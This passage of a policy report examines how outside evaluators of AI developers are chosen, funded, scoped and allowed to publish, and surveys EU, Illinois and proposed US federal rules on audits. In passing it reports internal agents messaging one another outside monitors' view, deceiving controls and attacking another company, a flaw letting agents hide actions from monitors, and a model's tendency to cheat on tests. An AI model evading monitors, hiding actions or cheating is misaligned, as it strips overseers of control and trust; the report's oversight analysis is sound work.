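| METR at OpenAI | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a preliminary agreement to test monitoring | – | – | – | none |
| Transluce at OpenAI | quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | six weeks from early December | – | controls its report; OpenAI can redact; no results on internal-only models | none, but OpenAI covers computing |

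### Who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose the outsiders who examine them. A company can benefit from this without corrupting anyone, by picking a team whose past reports were mild or one with little experience in the area where the company has a problem. It could also commission several assessments and publicise the most favourable one.

A favourable verdict can become much weaker evidence of low risk if companies commission several assessments and publish only the best. Suppose an assessor gives a favourable verdict on 90% of low-risk companies and 20% of high-risk ones. A single favourable verdict is then 4.5 times as likely if the risk is low. But if each company commissions five independent assessments, the chance of at least one favourable verdict is 67% (1 − 0.8^5) for a high-risk company and almost 100% for a low-risk one. If each publishes only its best result,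 a favourable verdict is just 1.5 times as likely when the risk is low.

The remedy is to announce every assessment before it starts, so that people notice if a report never appears. OpenAI and Anthropic have done this for the evaluators in the table. This improves on METR's assessment of four companies earlier in 2026, when a company could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff who will work on its premises, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. This is a normal precaution for people who will handle secrets, but a company could use the same power to keep out a known critic. Publishing how many people it rejected, and why, would make that harder.

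Even an evaluator whom the company did not choose might hope to work there one day. The usual safeguards are to disclose such conflicts of interest and to require a cooling-off period, a minimum wait before moving from one organisation to another. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded evaluators include both. METR says that it tries to reduce conflicts and that it discloses the remaining ones in its reports.

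Conflicts of interest can also affect a whole organisation. Thezvi cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The owners of a small firm have a reason to please a possible buyer, although Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values its independence. Thezvi also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. Such work could make models safer, but it does not deserve the same weight as an outside audit.

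The companies worry about a different conflict of interest, which is that evaluators will take secrets to a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion in October included having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Such a ban would reduce leaks, but it would also make evaluators more dependent on one company and make scarce experts less available to others.

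Evaluators can protect secrets in other ways. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Theft is still a risk. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key to public models from METR in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

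### Who pays

Donors fund METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but receives access and tokens from the companies it works with. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Free computing for an assessment is hard to object to, because nobody could do the assessment without it. When an evaluator also uses free computing for other research, that part is closer to a gift, and losing it would hurt the evaluator.

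Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI provides the computing, devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI therefore has little it can threaten to withhold, but only evaluators with other income can do the work. Donors may have their own interests, such as shares in an AI company or strong views about AI risk, so evaluators should disclose who funds them.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture raises a more serious concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for the work of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators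 should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

The other business probably matters more than the fee. A company that sells its client only an evaluation risks only that contract if it writes a harsh report, whereas Accenture could damage a much larger partnership. Accountants face the same problem, and American law bars them from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. Statements from Anthropic and Faculty are welcome but do not remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic has been open about the direct payment and accepts that standards for funding are not settled. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

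One proposed solution is a pooled fund. Every developer would pay into it, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing, and an independent body would hire the evaluators. No company could then punish a critical evaluator by withholding the fee. The fund's board would have to be independent of the developers, or they could still influence the evaluators through it. The fund also would not solve the problem with Accenture unless it refused to hire evaluators that do other business with the company they are assessing.

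Anthropic says it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. For now this is the simplest way to avoid having developers pay their evaluators directly, though it would be hard to extend to every developer. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, regular audits of several companies would cost millions of dollars a year, and donors might not keep paying for them.

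### Who sets the scope

A company that is free to define the question can get a true and favourable answer that misleads people. Apollo Research will examine four claims about OpenAI's models, including that the models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. If Apollo finds no such attempts, the finding will not cover models or periods outside the agreement.

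OpenAI can refuse to provide information if doing so is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to refuse just because the information is unfavourable. This promise is valuable but hard to enforce, because unfavourable information about an advanced model will often be commercially sensitive too.

METR has more freedom within its part of the programme. OpenAI chose the training run, its largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training by reward), but METR will set its own priorities within that run and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. It can follow up anything odd it finds without renegotiating the assessment, as long as it stays within the same run and the agreed access.

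The main safeguard against a narrow scope is to publish its limits. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the conditions of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will also describe its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare arrangements without having to work out what each company means by "deep access". But someone still has to check whatever the published limits show was left out.

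The main public dispute about OpenAI's pilots is also over their scope. Altman promised in September that evaluators would have employee-like access to internal systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the pilots fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

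OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The critics are right that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Thezvi agrees that the pilots do not meet the commitment, though he welcomes them and considers all four evaluators good choices. He also notes that OpenAI linked the pilots to the White House accord without mentioning what Altman had promised. OpenAI reasonably defends starting small, but it does not explain why Anthropic could give METR much broader access a month earlier. Transluce and OpenAI intend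 to carry out a fuller assessment early in 2027, which will show whether the access deepens, but they have not yet settled the details.

Access to employees matters because they can tell an evaluator where to look. At OpenAI, some employees had seen the agents' messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An outside evaluator who could speak only to people the company had selected might never have met those employees.

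### Who controls the report

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The two people said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened in talks with some evaluators.

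Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

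These replies partly confirm the story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI confirmed that it wanted to make redactions. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but if the contract defines "confidential" broadly, the company can block publication of almost any finding that relies on inside access.

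The right to disclose a redaction is a partial safeguard that evaluators have not always had. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks in July and August testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators did not verify this.

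The November pilots have better terms, with two notable restrictions. Under one, Apollo Research cannot publish something it learns in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from an employee's mistake or a misunderstood remark. It also gives the company a say over some of the most useful evidence, and employees may speak less freely if they expect Apollo to ask OpenAI to confirm what they said.

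Transluce's restriction is harder to justify. Its staff will be able to study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about it. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was also internal-only. Under the same terms, an evaluator who had noticed the danger beforehand could have told OpenAI but not the public. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is above the company's executives.

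### What heavy redaction looks like

In the autumn of 2026, METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The project shows what evaluators can achieve when they have deep access and the company can redact. It began before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its overall conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

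ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports Anthropic's defence of the redactions, given by its co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk that worries METR.

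That argument has some force, since fast progress is the danger under discussion. It also suits a company that was about to sell shares to the public, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion more important. Another evaluator could review the evidence under the same confidentiality terms, so readers would not have to rely on METR's judgement alone.

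Even so, the public learned something from METR that it would not have learned from Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the factor might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

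The public statement was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator without access to the private report could not have compared it with the public statement.

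### Who can end the access

Evaluators may soften a report themselves, even if the company doesn't censor it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access involves a trade-off, whether or not anyone says so. METR and Redwood Research described this pressure after the Hugging Face investigation. They changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

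Self-censorship is harder to deal with than redaction, because nobody can count the sentences an evaluator decided not to write. The best available evidence is how evaluators behave over time and how companies respond. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its view that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic later gave METR more access. One case doesn't show that criticism is always safe, and METR, with its donors and reputation, can withstand the loss of a company's goodwill more easily than a small firm can.

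Fixed terms and a way to appeal would help smaller evaluators. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, or go to the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it belongs to the foundation's board, so evaluators still cannot appeal to anyone outside the organisation. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter calling for evaluators to be protected from retaliation and to have broad access and independent control of their findings.

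People who test public products without an invitation could lose their accounts or face legal action, even when they find a serious flaw, because a developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to get harmful answers. Legal protection for good-faith testing, often called a safe harbour, would prevent this if the researcher followed agreed rules, such as harming nobody and giving the developer time to fix a flaw before publishing it. This would preserve a source of criticism that does not depend on an invitation, though it would not give anyone access to internal models.

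UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison holds for working on site and having access to records, but not for authority. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot remove examiners whose findings it dislikes, because they are there by law.

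## What laws and voluntary commitments require

Few AI evaluators have a legal right to be inside the companies they examine, though lawmakers have begun to change that. As of early December 2026, European regulators could demand access to a leading model, Illinois had passed a law requiring annual audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would go further than either.

| Instrument | Companies covered | Evaluator | Access | Start | Maximum penalty |
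|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | the European Commission or experts it appoints | the model, including source code | 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | signatories with the most capable models | qualified outsiders the developer appoints | "appropriate" | 2 August 2025 | none of its own; fines under the AI Act |
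| Illinois SB 315 | frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | an auditor the developer hires | materials "reasonably necessary" | 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | large frontier developers | none required | – | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), large developers | over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | an auditor the developer hires | materials, records, staff and systems | one year after enactment | $1 million per violation per day |
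| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | a government-licensed verifier the developer hires | the same, unredacted | one year after the first suitable licence | $1 million per violation per day |
| White House accord | six signatories | an outside auditor or evaluator | not specified | no date | none |

### The European Union

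Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents leave doubt about compliance with the law. It can also evaluate one to investigate *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, but it does not have to test every model.

Provisions for routine outside testing come from the Code of Practice, which describes one way to meet the Act's duties. Signing is voluntary but brings a "presumption of conformity", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This means regulators assume that a company following the Code is complying with the Act, which reduces its paperwork. Signatories must send regulators a report on each model before releasing it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists external evaluations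 among the report's contents.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter requires independent external evaluations. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exceptions. A developer can skip these evaluations if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exception relies partly on comparable benchmark scores. Models that score similarly on a small computing budget can differ greatly in ability, so a developer could exempt a model that is more dangerous than its predecessor.

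The definition of "appropriate" in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and newer methods that go beyond it. Access levels AL1 to AL3 follow these standards in order. Under the Code, appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. On that reading, evaluators of a leading new model should usually get AL2 access and the 20 business days that the Code suggests for most evaluations. However, the developer can still argue that less is appropriate, and an evaluator who disagrees has no right under the Code to demand more.

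### State laws in the United States

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Each year, an auditor must assess a developer's internal controls and check whether the developer has complied with the law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from making companies document their safety processes to making them show that the processes work.

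One of the law's central requirements is that developers write, publish and follow a safety framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the Senate's version of the bill, lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can forbid note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

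The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. These rules would give auditors some of the protection that OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluators have had to negotiate, but the first audits are more than a year away.

New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 have similar definitions and thresholds but require no independent audit. Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers who volunteered, and that those developers get some legal protection in return. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, which could help developers find competent auditors or could expose dishonest ones. Neither bill proposed giving auditors a right to enter a company without its consent.

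### The federal bill and the White House accord

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have an annual audit much like the one in Illinois, but the auditor could also demand access to staff and systems. Very large developers would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their framework and safeguards are adequate. The verifier could therefore fail a company that passed its audit by faithfully following a weak framework.

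The verifier's work would cover models in internal use as well as released ones. The verifier would report at least every six months to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the report first. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) adds that a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend work on the model, initially for up to 45 days. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day.

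The bill's standard for an adequate safeguard is loose because it allows any risk that a model's expected benefits outweigh. A company that forecasts large enough benefits could therefore justify a considerable chance of catastrophe. Two competent verifiers who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the bill was waiting for a committee hearing, which its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped would happen in November. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by the end of the session in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, but *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (AP, 2026) reports that President Trump has bristled at anything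 that could hinder the industry. The bill would also override state audit rules like those in Illinois, so passing it could eliminate the only audits that American law now requires.

A rival proposal would have the government do the testing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, which would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model before release, extendable by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to release the model. An executive order from June lets developers offer the government early access for up to 30 days, but explicitly does not authorise mandatory approval.

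For now, the national commitment is the White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September. The signatories will work with an outside evaluator to assess whether their "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A committee of each company's board will receive the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The accord also does not give the evaluator a right to publish.

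### Would an outsider have found what OpenAI missed?

The Hugging Face incident is a useful hypothetical test of these instruments. OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages on 12 May 2026 and attacked another company two months later. The Commission's powers began about three weeks after the attack, and none of the American audit duties existed at the time. An outsider could have noticed the danger by reading the agents' records, talking to the employees who saw the messages in late May, or asking which tests OpenAI's monitors covered.

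The European rules would probably not have been enough. External evaluators working under the Code could have tested GPT-5.6 Sol and seen its tendency to cheat, as some evaluators did, but those tests would not have revealed the message board. The Commission could have asked for more if it had suspected a problem, but it had little reason to before July. It is also unclear how far the Commission's powers extend to a research model that a company never intends to sell. The proposed NSA review has the same gap because it takes place before a release.

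The result in Illinois would depend on what OpenAI had promised in its framework. If it had promised that monitors would read the reasoning of every internal agent, an auditor could have discovered that they did not cover this evaluation. If it had promised less, OpenAI could have complied fully and still had the gap. Such an audit is good at finding broken promises, but developers often promise nothing about the risks they have missed. The accord has a similar weakness. Because OpenAI had not set its monitors to watch this evaluation, an evaluator could have truthfully reported that they were operating as intended.

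A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have had the best chance, because it could have demanded the records, spoken to the employees and criticised the monitoring as inadequate. Timing would still have mattered. If an auditor spent 30 days on site once a year, at a random time, the chance that the visit would overlap the 60 days between the first message and the attack would be about (60 + 30)/365, or 25%. Two evenly spaced visits would raise it to 49%. The bill calls for ongoing assessment, which would help if the verifier were there most of the time. Even then, a verifier could have missed or mishandled the signs, as OpenAI's own staff did.

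The definitions of a reportable incident differ too. In the Illinois Senate's text, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, while the federal bill would count any loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably have been reportable under the federal definition, but under the Illinois one only if the agents' deception of OpenAI's controls had materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

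### The case for a mandate

The simplest argument for a legal duty is that companies can withdraw voluntary access, as METR's pilot allowed its four participating companies to do. Voluntary schemes also reach the companies most willing to accept scrutiny, which may not be the ones that most need it. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, a group that wants to slow AI development, told CBS News that companies probably won't do enough unless governments step in (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). OpenAI supports the bill's mandatory audits, but not the whole bill.

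During the drafting of the European Code, interface's *Position Statement* argued for mandatory outside assessment, citing the scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing, where profit and internal conflicts of interest undermined safety or honesty. But Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, as the law required, and those auditors approved accounts that turned out to be false. These two scandals are better evidence that auditors need independence and skill than that a legal requirement is enough.

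### The case against moving too fast

The main practical worry is that there are too few qualified evaluators. METR, for example, already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, describes a hypothetical system in which three firms qualify as inspectors and every appointment takes nine months. The shortage would then keep new products off the market even though no official had judged them unsafe. The federal bill would exempt small companies from the licensed review, so this objection applies mostly to very large developers and firms growing into that category.

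Each instrument deals with the shortage differently. The European Code excuses a developer that can't find an evaluator, so the developer can release products without an outside check. Illinois gives the market until 2028 to grow. The federal bill ties the start of licensed reviews to when the first licensed verifier has room for a client. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027 and the Commerce Department took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, the first reviews might not be due until late August 2028. But a single licensed verifier with capacity would start the countdown to reviews for every very large developer, including those it had no time to serve.

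A second worry is that audits will become paperwork. A developer can make a compliance audit easier to pass by promising less in its framework, although Illinois requires it to publish a justification for any important change. Under the federal bill, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved later proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a good enough fix. That would give verifiers a reason to list every weakness they could think of, making it harder for regulators to find the important ones.

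Testing also changes little if nobody has to act on the results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that a paper she co-wrote also warns that companies could capture their evaluators and that rules could protect large firms from competitors. The article adds that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights. The Illinois law and the federal bill have the same focus. Their definitions of catastrophic risk start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A medical chatbot that gave thousands of people slightly worse advice would not meet either definition.

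These objections are stronger against writing specific tests into law than against a legal right of access. A list of required tests would soon be out of date, and with too few experts, evaluators would be more likely to run through it mechanically. A right to see records and question staff doesn't go out of date in the same way, and even a small team can use it selectively.

### What evaluators should disclose

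Official guidance on disclosure is more settled than the law on access, though nobody has to follow it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department as part of the International Network's series, recommends as much transparency as possible. At a minimum, evaluators should state:

- what question the test was meant to answer, and for which uses
- what they measured and how, including how far people checked any automatic grading
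- which version of the model or system they tested, with its settings
- how uncertain the results are and where they may not apply
- any conflict of interest, including their relationship with the developer

The guidance gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a model that scores 87% may be no better. Even when the intervals overlap, though, Miller's question-by-question comparison may show a difference between the two models.

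ISED also says to withhold dangerous technical content, methods for getting around safeguards, and enough of the test questions to keep them out of future training data. Evaluators can still describe how they built and checked a secret test, or publish made-up sample questions. What they withhold should depend on the reader. A developer may need the full details of an attack to fix the weakness, and a government institute may need them to check the finding. The public can usually judge the result from a general description.

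The minimum list does not include access that an evaluator requested and the company refused. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers to report any material limit on their access, and Transluce has promised to do so at OpenAI.
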